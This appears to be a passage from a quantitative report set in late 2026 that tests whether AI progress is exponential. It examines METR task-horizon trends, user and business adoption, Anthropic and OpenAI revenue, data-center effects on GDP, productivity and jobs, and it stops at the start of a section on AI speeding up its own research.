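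METR has only a few tasks that test judgment. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They made some progress on designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Opus 5.5, but METR's staff still found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Two grades a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

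### Whether the faster pace is a one-time gain

The usual explanation for the speed-up since 2024 is that developers gave reinforcement learning a much larger share of their compute, which can happen only once.

Suppose a developer's training compute grows 5× a year, and the share spent on reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% over two years. Reinforcement-learning compute then grows 1,250× over the two years (50× from the larger share and 25× from the larger budget), or about 35× a year. Once the share stops rising, this growth falls to 5× a year. If horizons grow as a power of reinforcement-learning compute, their doubling time would then lengthen by a factor of ln 35 / ln 5, or about 2.2, from 89 days to about 197. The shares are invented, so the match with the long-run doubling time of 196 days is a coincidence, but shares of this size would be enough to explain the whole speed-up.

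If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every 89 days for two years, it would end up 22 times as long as if it had doubled every 196 days. Progress at the slower pace would take another 2.4 years to reach the same length. This lead would remain even if growth then returned to the slower pace.

Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures dominated by mathematics and programming, but not on WeirdML, which is consistent with reinforcement learning being the cause. This doesn't show that the gain will run out, since developers may also find ways to get more from each unit of reinforcement-learning compute.

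Early results suggested that reinforcement learning had a smaller effect. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought that much larger reinforcement-learning runs might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell far short of that. The horizon's doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, so growth was about 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. If reinforcement learning contributed no more than that, growth should also slow less when its contribution levels off.

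By November 2026, the predicted return to the old doubling time of 196 days had not happened. The latest estimate, about 110 days, is 21 days longer than the previous estimate of 89. But the two estimates used different sets of tasks, and an earlier change of tasks had moved the post-2023 figure by 34 days, so the increase is poor evidence of a slowdown.

AI's contribution to research may also be speeding up progress. METR studied this effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3× to 3×, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase. The comparison period already includes the boom in reinforcement learning,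 so that boom alone would not explain a further doubling of the pace.

That evidence is difficult to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The result also concerns only one company, and it is about a capability index rather than time horizons. The best public scores on Epoch AI's index have stayed close to their straight-line trend. The result weakens the case for an imminent slowdown but doesn't rule one out.

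Developers don't publish the share of compute they give to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't calculate when that share will level off. They can track the time horizon instead. From 40 hours in November 2026, it would grow to about 145 hours a year later if it doubles every 196 days, or about 400 hours if it doubles every 110 days. To tell these rates apart, METR will need enough tasks that take a person one to three months.

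## Users, adoption and revenue

An AI company's revenue is the product of three quantities that grow at different rates:

revenue = number of users × use per user × price per unit of use

The number of users can't exceed the population, but one person can run many AI agents at once, so use per user has no such limit. In 2026, user numbers for the best-known services grew about 1.5×, while the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in ten months.

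### User counts

OpenAI and Google announce their own user numbers. The count for May 2025 comes from mr-branding (2025), a marketing blog.

| Service | Period | Users | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, weekly | November 2023 to October 2025 | 100 million to 800 million | 3.0× |
| All OpenAI products, weekly | October 2025 to September 2026 | 800 million to 1.2 billion | 1.5× |
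| Gemini app, monthly | May to October 2025 | 400 million to 650 million | 3.2× |
| Gemini app, monthly | October 2025 to October 2026 | 650 million to 1 billion | 1.5× |

The doubling time for OpenAI's users rose from 7.6 months to more than 20, although the number of users added per year rose slightly, from about 365 million in the first period to about 400 million in the second. The true slowdown is probably larger, because the 800 million figure counts only ChatGPT users, while the 1.2 billion figure counts users of any OpenAI product. ChatGPT's user base therefore probably grew by less than 1.5×.

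A person who opens Gemini once a month counts as a monthly user but would be missing from most weekly counts, so the table can't show which service is larger. Many people use both services, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

### The Bass model

Marketing researchers often describe this kind of slowdown with a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. Some people adopt a product on their own initiative, and others imitate people who already have it. If M people could ever adopt and N have done so,

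dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

where p is the rate at which people adopt independently and q is the strength of imitation. M − N is the number of people left to win over. With p = 0, the equation is the logistic equation with r = q. The number of new adopters per year is largest when slightly less than half of M has adopted, but the growth rate relative to N falls from the start.

A Bass curve that starts from zero at ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 passes through all three OpenAI counts if p is about 0.04, q is about 1.2 and M is 1.5 billion.

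| November of | Users on the curve | Added that year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 110 million | 110 million | |
| 2024 | 400 million | 290 million | 3.6× |
| 2025 | 870 million | 470 million | 2.2× |
| 2026 | 1,250 million | 380 million | 1.4× |
| 2027 | 1,420 million | 170 million | 1.1× |

Three counts are just enough to determine the curve's three constants, so the fit is not evidence for the model. The curve also gives about 400 million weekly users for December 2024, when OpenAI reported 300 million, a count not used in the fit. The fitted ceiling is very sensitive to the last count. If 100 million of the 1.2 billion people used only OpenAI's other products, the ceiling for ChatGPT would fall to 1.25 billion.

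The ceiling, M, can also change. About 6 billion people use the internet, so a ceiling of 1.5 billion would mean that three quarters of them never become weekly users. A cheaper or more useful product could attract some of those people, and the model cannot predict that. Bass designed the model for first purchases of goods such as refrigerators, so it also leaves out people who try a service and stop.

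### How many adults use AI, and how often

Surveys avoid the double counting by asking people whether they use any AI service. In early 2026, about half of US adults did. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that 51% did not use chatbots. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) found that 50% had used AI services in the past week, based on a March poll run with Epoch AI.

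Edison Research (2026) found 52% weekly use in February and 65% in May. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) also reports 65% in May, but its comparison figure of 52% dates from early 2025. The same 13-point rise therefore took three months in Edison Research's series and more than a year in Rainie and Anderson's. According to PPC Land, Edison Research added Meta AI to its questionnaire in March. People who used only Meta AI would have started to count as users then, which may explain part of the difference.

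Use is still rising in all of these surveys, but they can't show whether its growth is speeding up. The share of adults can grow from 65% by a factor of at most 1.54 before reaching 100%.

Frequent use has more room to grow. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. That pace, 8× a year, can't last, because the share would reach 100% in under ten months. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) reports that the October survey of 2,015 adults changed the top answer to "5 or more days", so its results don't continue the series and can't be used to measure how quickly growth is slowing.

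Estimates of frequent use also depend on the survey question. Pew Research Center found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily in February. A month later, Epoch AI's figure for use on at least six days a week was a third of that. People may report more frequent use when asked about their habits than when asked to count days. Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* describes frequent use as flat, but the survey question went only to people who were already familiar with AI tools. If that group is growing, a flat share still means that the number of frequent users is rising.

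Gallup found that the share of employees using AI at work rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in early 2026, or about 1.4× a year (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026). Only 13% used it daily.

### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that did rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that it grew 1.68× in the year to September 2025.

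The bureau then changed the question twice, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025, it asked about using AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about any business function, and the share jumped to about 17%. In October 2026, after an executive order, it replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists 24.6% for the last survey with the old term and 24.2% and 25.0% for the next two, so the new term has made little visible difference so far.

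Adoption appears to nearly double within weeks across the first change, so only the surveys between the two changes are useful for measuring growth. Each business answers once every 12 weeks, so the average of six surveys is steadier than any single survey.

| Six surveys ending | Average share of firms using AI | Growth since the row above, as a yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2026 | 17.9% | |
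| April 19, 2026 | 18.9% | 1.3× |
| July 12, 2026 | 20.8% | 1.5× |
| October 4, 2026 | 23.3% | 1.6× |

Business adoption sped up during 2026. Growing percentage-point gains are normal in the first half of an S-curve, but a Bass curve with a fixed ceiling can't produce a rising growth factor. The ceiling may have risen because better models gave more firms a use for AI. Seasonal swings could also explain some of the pattern, and less than a year of comparable data is too little to rule them out. At 1.6× a year, every firm would be using AI in about three years, so growth has to slow before then.

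The survey caused a false alarm in September 2025, when a chart from the investment firm Apollo appeared to show adoption at firms with at least 250 employees falling from about 14% to 12% within weeks. Willison found that, with the broader question, the share among these firms rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October.

Businesses have become fairly good at predicting their own AI adoption. In a US Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison reported by TechInformed, firms in the third quarter of 2023 expected the share using AI to rise by more than a quarter within six months, but it rose by only 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. A Federal Reserve (2026) note reports a similar match for the first half of 2025.

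Much higher adoption figures usually measure something different. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms had 32% of all employees. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, though the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. A firm counts as an adopter whether one employee asks a chatbot a question or hundreds of agents run all day, so adoption can level off long before use does.

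### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies usually report growth in annualized revenue, also called run-rate revenue. Forlini (2026) describes this as an informal measure that a company may extrapolate from as little as one day's revenue (*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

Anthropic's annualized revenue grew about 10× in 2025. It was $9 billion at the end of that year, more than $30 billion in early April 2026 and more than $47 billion in May, according to company announcements collected by Willison (2026). TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) reports that it had reached about $81 billion by October 31, up $10 billion in a month.

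Actual revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, as Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reported. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, close to the annualized $71 billion at the end of September, so the two measures agree well on the level. The growth factor depends much more on the period:

| Anthropic's revenue | Growth factor per year |
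|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 against third quarter of 2025 | 12.3× |
| Third quarter of 2026 against second quarter | 5.9× |
| Annualized, mid-May to end of September 2026 | 3.0× |
| Annualized, October 2026 alone | 4.9× |

The first row is the 1,127% increase in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). This figure is accurate but overstates the recent pace because it includes the burst of early 2026. The second row uses the $10.9 billion that Anthropic projected for the second quarter, from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Augment points out that companies define run rate differently, and the third row could be distorted if Anthropic changed its definition between its spring announcements and its stock-market filing. The filing warns that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

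OpenAI's revenue growth has stopped, at least for now. Forlini reports that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI was still predicting at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Both articles attribute the stall to the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 models. The setback could be temporary, and two flat months are too few to establish a ceiling.

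OpenAI's annualized figure also includes a forecast. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says the company combines revenue from active subscriptions with projected customer usage. Huxiu puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which makes OpenAI's about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year. OpenAI's annualized figure at the end of that quarter was $50 billion, 25% higher. Revenue had been growing 50% a quarter, fast enough to explain the gap. If annualized revenue then stayed at $50 billion, OpenAI would still bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. Journalists covering its quarterly revenue could therefore report strong growth months after the growth ended.

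### Averaging a fast grower and a slow one

The two companies together had about $131 billion in annualized revenue at the end of October. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading labs' total grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at a pace of 8× a year in early 2026. This looks superexponential, but a total can speed up when none of its parts does. Suppose one company grows 10× a year and another 3×:

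| Year | Fast company | Slow company | Total | Growth factor of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | |
| 1 | 100 | 270 | 370 | 3.7× |
| 2 | 1,000 | 810 | 1,810 | 4.9× |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2,430 | 12,430 | 6.9× |

The total's growth factor rises towards 10× because the faster-growing company makes up an increasing share of the total. Todd saw the same effect in the real figures, with OpenAI growing 3× to 4× a year and Anthropic 10×. In spring 2026, Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep growing 10× a year once it had most of the revenue, or would slow to OpenAI's rate because it had no more market share to win.

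So far it looks more like the second. Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed to between 3× and 5× a year, while OpenAI's revenue has gone flat. Total revenue grew at a rate of 6.5× a year from January to August and about 4× a year in September and October. But a chip shortage could also have slowed Anthropic. Todd thought its early growth rate was unsustainable partly because there wasn't enough compute to serve that many customers.

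Adding the labs' revenue to that of cloud companies causes a different error, because it counts some money more than once. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model. The cloud company keeps $20 and passes $80 to the lab, which spends $60 of it on renting chips from the same cloud company. The cloud company can book $160 and the lab $80, for a total of $240, although the customer spent only $100. If an app maker resold the model, its revenue would be added to the total too. A measure of demand for AI should count only payments by final customers.

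### How revenue can outgrow the number of users

Revenue from existing users can grow if more of them start paying, if they use AI more, or if they switch to more expensive products. Over 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, according to Huxiu. That is about 8% of OpenAI's weekly users, so the number of subscribers could grow severalfold even if nobody new signed up. Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from users who don't pay, but it brings in only $3 billion a year, about 6% of revenue.

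OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 2.4×, from about $21 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in November 2026. Its user count grew 1.5× over roughly the same period, so revenue per user grew about 1.6×, to $42 a year.

Anthropic depends far less on the number of people who use its products. Epoch AI found that between 3.0% and 4.4% of US adults used Claude each week in March and April 2026, while the company's revenue was multiplying. PitchBook (2026) reports that about 80% of that revenue came from businesses and that more than 1,000 customers paid over $1 million a year. A customer paying $1 million a year brings in about as much revenue as 4,000 people on $20-a-month subscriptions.

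Agents make such bills possible. A person can read only so many chatbot answers in a day, but an agent can work for hours unattended, and one employee can start dozens. Epoch AI estimated in October that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. This use brings OpenAI no revenue, but it shows how quickly a nearly fixed group of people can increase its use. Doubling every month would multiply use by 4,096 in a year, so this pace must be brief too.

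Use can also grow faster than revenue, because AI keeps getting cheaper. If revenue triples while the average price per token halves, customers are using six times as many tokens.

### Where the ceiling lies

AI revenue cannot exceed what customers would otherwise spend on the same work, plus what they would pay for work that nobody does today. Companies and governments spend somewhat over $1 trillion a year on software. Wages and other labor income total about $55 trillion a year, roughly half of world output.

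| Possible ceiling | Multiple of the two labs' revenue | Time to reach it at 4× a year | At 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software budgets, $1.3 trillion | 10 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| A tenth of labor income, $5.5 trillion | 42 | 2.7 years | 5.4 years |
| All labor income, $55 trillion | 420 | 4.4 years | 8.7 years |

AI companies would collect the full wage bill only if they charged as much as the workers they replaced. Todd estimates that Anthropic's agents can do an hour-long coding task for $0.30, compared with $30 for a person. At 1% of the wage, doing all the world's paid work would bring in $550 billion a year, only about four times the two labs' revenue in October. Revenue could be higher if the low price led customers to order far more work than they bought from people.

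Prices could also rise. Todd suggests that if AI could fully replace a remote office worker while chips remained scarce, buyers might bid up the rent of one H100 from about $2 an hour towards $50, a typical hourly wage for white-collar work. Competition and more chips would push the rent down. The limit on revenue therefore depends at least as much on the supply of computing power as on how much human work AI can do.

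## Productivity, employment and economic output

AI's economic impact would be exponential if its contribution to output kept doubling and the doublings appeared in official statistics. So far they haven't. But a small contribution can double several times before it stands out from the economy's ordinary ups and downs. Suppose that using AI raises US output by 0.1% today, and that this gain doubles every year:

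| Year | Output gained from AI | Added to growth that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 6.4% | 3.2 |

The Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that US gross domestic product (GDP) grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, then raised the figure to 4.3% a month later (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). In the table, AI adds more to growth than that 0.9-point revision only in year 5. Annual figures are steadier than quarterly ones, so economists might notice AI's effect a little earlier, but they would still miss several doublings. The national accounts also have no line for AI, so economists have to infer its effect (Highfill and Samuels, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*,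 2026).

### Growth from building data centers

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Building data centers adds to spending now, and using AI may let people produce more per hour. Only the gains in output per hour could keep doubling for long, because investment can't outgrow the economy that pays for it.

The construction boom is easy to see in the data, but it adds less to GDP than its size suggests. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. When a company imports a server for $100,000, investment and imports both rise by that amount, so the purchase adds nothing to GDP.

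Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate the boom's net effect. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumes that 75% of this went to imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP. The full model also gives a gain of about 0.3%, with unemployment 0.1 percentage points lower. Including the effect of rising share prices, which encourage people to spend more, brings the gain to 0.6% of GDP and the fall in unemployment to 0.3 points.

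Investment in AI hardware was $697 billion, or 2.1% of GDP, above its 2022 level, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Treating that increase as AI's contribution to GDP would give a figure seven times Furman's estimate of the buildout's effect. Investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to the first estimate, reported in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). At that rate, it would double in 2.2 years.

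Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, attributes the later upward revision partly to the AI buildout. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) adds that AI-related imports were also revised up, and that AI spending and AI-related imports made contributions to growth of about equal size. These contributions have opposite signs, so they roughly cancel.

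Investment adds to GDP growth only while it is rising. In Furman's model, if the buildout levels off at 1.6% of GDP above trend, GDP is 0.45% higher by the end of 2028 than it would have been without the buildout. If the buildout keeps growing by half a percent of GDP a year, the gain is 0.7%. If the boom ends and the stock gains disappear, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after.

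The boom may also displace other investment by pushing up interest rates. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

### Growth from using AI

Gains from AI use should appear in labor productivity, which is output per hour worked. It rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that rate it would double in 33 years. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6% for the third quarter alone. That estimate is probably too low because it came before GDP was revised upward, but one quarter is a poor guide to a trend. Since the start of 2025, quarterly GDP growth has ranged from 0.1% to 4.3% at annual rates.

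Productivity has grown faster than its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, and AI seems to explain little of this. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the gains. Industries that use more AI had faster productivity growth, but AI use explained little of the overall shift. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They think the pickup mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code.

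Labor productivity can rise just because workers get more equipment, so a data-center boom could raise it without any improvement in how people work. Total factor productivity (TFP) excludes the contribution of equipment and other resources. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* describes recent gains in labor productivity as solid but TFP growth as relatively modest. That would fit with investment, rather than better ways of working, explaining much of the gain.

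Official statistics may also miss some benefits. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study of nearly 490,000 corporate earnings calls found no measurable gain in aggregate productivity, though one of the researchers suggested that AI might already be producing gains that the statistics can't detect (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026). For example, a free chatbot answer that saves someone an evening of reading adds almost nothing to GDP.

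### Jobs

US unemployment fell by a tenth of a percentage point in November 2026, to 4.0%. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but the rate fell because the labor force shrank by about 178,000, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Forecasters had expected a gain of around 90,000 jobs.

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in an economy with roughly 160 million jobs. The count leaves out positions that companies stop filling. It may also include cuts that would have happened anyway, since blaming AI looks better for a company than blaming weak sales. Goldman also used a model to estimate AI's net effect on employment, which put the drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in June.

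A cumulative count of job cuts can never fall, so monthly numbers are better for detecting a decline. According to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which Lichtenberg cites, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October, the lowest monthly number of the year. Extrapolating from the rise to May would have greatly overestimated the October number.

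Construction has gained more jobs than AI-attributed layoffs have removed. Goldman estimates that the kinds of construction most exposed to data centers have 319,000 more jobs than they would under the industry's normal trend, up from 212,000 in its June report. These jobs last only while construction continues, and most don't suit laid-off workers such as graphic designers.

AI may already be hurting some workers' job prospects. Unemployment among young tech workers has risen above the rate for tech workers overall, and Goldman finds that industries with higher AI adoption tend to have weaker job growth. The correlation is statistically significant but doesn't prove that AI is the cause. Technology companies, for instance, hired heavily during the pandemic and might have cut back even without AI.

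Lichtenberg (2026) reported in October, in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, that Goldman also estimates AI could eventually displace one in 11 workers, or roughly 15 million people. That would be about 70 times the number of layoffs counted so far. Companies have tended to wait for recessions to make automation layoffs, so low numbers during an expansion are only mildly reassuring.

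### METR's trials with software developers

Programming is among the tasks AI does best, but even there the time it saves has been hard to measure. From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they intended to do. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed it had made them faster.

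METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taking 18% less time per task means finishing about 22% more tasks in an hour. Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

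The developers' choices also distorted the later results. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

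A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it helps most. In a made-up example, a developer has ten tasks that each take 20 hours without AI. AI cuts two of them to two hours each and the other eight to 19 hours each, which saves 22% of the time overall. If the developer keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

METR therefore thinks its later estimates are probably lower bounds, and calls them very weak evidence about the size of the change. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to report how long each task took. The trials suggest AI helped these developers more by late 2025 than early in the year, but they don't give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect or its growth rate.

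### From a task to the whole economy

Even a large and certain gain on one task can be a small gain for the economy. The standard way to calculate this is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Applied to tasks, it gives

gain in aggregate productivity ≈ share of total costs × proportional saving

where the share covers only the tasks that AI affects. If those tasks make up 5% of the economy's costs and AI makes them 30% cheaper, aggregate productivity rises by about 5% × 30% = 1.5%. Spread over ten years, that is 0.15 percentage points a year, which nobody could pick out of the quarterly data.

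This helps explain why Goldman found no link between AI and productivity across the whole economy but a gain of about 30% in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*). Producing 30% more per hour cuts the cost of each unit by 23%. If those two uses made up 3% of all costs, the gain across the economy would be 0.7%.

Light use shrinks the gain further. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If it doubled their speed during that time, they would get an extra 1.5 hours of work done in a 40-hour week, a gain of less than 4%. People may also overestimate their gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that US executives reported productivity gains, but that the measured gains were smaller.

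Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. Large changes shift the cost shares, and when every step of a job is necessary, that shift slows growth. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, AI can help with 50 of them, and AI halves the time needed for that part every year.

| Year | Hours on the part AI helps with | Hours on the rest | Total | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
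| 0 | 50 | 50 | 100 | |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 1.33× |
| 2 | 12.5 | 50 | 62.5 | 1.20× |
| 3 | 6.3 | 50 | 56.3 | 1.11× |
| 4 | 3.1 | 50 | 53.1 | 1.06× |
| 5 | 1.6 | 50 | 51.6 | 1.03× |

Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI takes over 50 of them. AI's speed on its half grows exponentially, doubling every year, but the output of the whole job levels off. It can never more than double, because the other 50 hours remain. This is an example of the bottleneck argument, that the slowest necessary step eventually limits output, whether that is a clinical trial, a building permit or a meeting that only people can hold.

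The argument assumes that every step is necessary. If customers can do without the slow step, they may buy more of what AI has made cheap, which would make the gain larger than Hulten's formula predicts. The limit also rises whenever AI can do more of the work. If AI could help with 90 of the 100 hours, output could grow tenfold instead of twofold.

### Estimates of the total effect

Most forecasts of AI's effect on the economy use some version of Hulten's formula, but their results differ greatly because they use different inputs. Acemoglu (2024) gives one of the lowest forecasts in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He took about 20% of tasks as exposed to AI, assumed that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those within ten years, and estimated an average saving of 27% on labor costs. Labor makes up about 57% of the cost of those tasks, so the productivity gain is 0.20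 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7% over the decade.

| Estimate | What it measures | Approximate gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Total factor productivity | 0.07 percentage points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) | Productivity and GDP | 0.15 |
| Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD (2025) | Labor productivity in the most exposed large economies, including the US | 0.4 to 1.3 |
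| Anthropic (2025) | US labor productivity | 1.8 |

The highest estimate is about 25 times the lowest. Part of the gap exists because some estimates are of labor productivity, which includes gains from the extra equipment that companies buy when AI makes it worthwhile. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks companies automate with AI and how much they save on each. If companies automated all the exposed tasks in Acemoglu's calculation and saved 80% on each instead of 27%, the gain over the decade would be 9% instead of 0.7%.

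Anthropic used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and found a time saving of about 80%. It then assumed that all US workers would adopt AI within ten years. The estimate left out the time people spend checking Claude's work outside the conversation, and nobody timed the tasks without AI, which is a serious weakness given METR's first trial. Acemoglu's inputs, by contrast, look too low for 2026, because they date from before agents could do tasks that take a person many hours. His figure for the saving comes from experiments with early chatbot-style tools, and his share of tasks worth automating comes from a study of computer vision.

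Penn Wharton expects AI to raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and nearly 3% by 2055, with the largest yearly boost in the early 2030s. This low estimate depends largely on slow adoption.

Each of these estimates is of a one-time rise in the level of output, spread over the years in which companies adopt AI, so none describes exponential impact in the sense of repeated doubling. Even an extra 1.8 percentage points of growth a year would make US productivity about 20% higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been. That would be historic, but the growth rate would roughly double once rather than keep doubling.

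### A lag or a lasting limit

Earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories with a small motor on each machine. Computers followed a similar course. According to Fortune (2026), massive investment in information technology between the 1970s and 1990s failed for years to make US firms more efficient.

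Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Companies have to retrain staff and redesign their work before a new technology raises their productivity. The national accounts mostly don't count that effort as output, so measured productivity growth is too low at first and too high later. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year and then assigns five of them to redesigning its processes. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity drops by 5%, although the five are building something valuable. When they return to production, the firm makes 110 units and measured productivity rises by 16%, although the lasting gain is only 10%.

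Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity but warn that absorbing a revolutionary technology has historically been slow. In the latest survey, a quarter of US businesses had used AI, most of them only lightly, so slow adoption can easily explain the small effect on productivity so far.

The more pessimistic explanation is that the bottlenecks will last. Much of the economy's work involves moving things, caring for people or taking legal responsibility, and cheap text and code don't speed it up much. On this view, even after companies finish reorganizing, AI may have greatly reduced only a small part of their costs.

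The two explanations predict different outcomes for the earliest adopters, such as computing and publishing, where more than 60% of firms already use AI. If the problem is a lag, TFP growth in these industries should rise above its past rate years before it does elsewhere. If the limit is lasting, their productivity should level off even as they use more AI, and a rising share of their costs should go to the steps that AI can't do. Comparing firms that have redesigned their work around AI with firms that only gave employees a chatbot would be more informative still, because the lag explanation predicts large gains only for the first group.

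A productivity boom would settle the question sooner than continued small gains would. If AI raised TFP growth by one percentage point a year for two years, the gain would be almost three times what Acemoglu predicted for a decade. Economists might be slow to recognize a boom, since according to the San Francisco Fed they noticed the productivity surge of the 1990s only when it was well under way. But ten more years of small gains would not prove a lasting limit, because factories had hardly begun to change after 14 years of electric power.

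## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI research is an unusual industry because its product could speed up its own work. When an AI lab works faster, it gets a better model sooner, and its researchers can use that model to work faster still. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this feedback loop and the work that AI would have to take over: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. The loop could make progress superexponential, but only if the supply of research grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

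### The research equation

Economists who study innovation often use an equation of this form:

g = c × A^(−β) × I^λ

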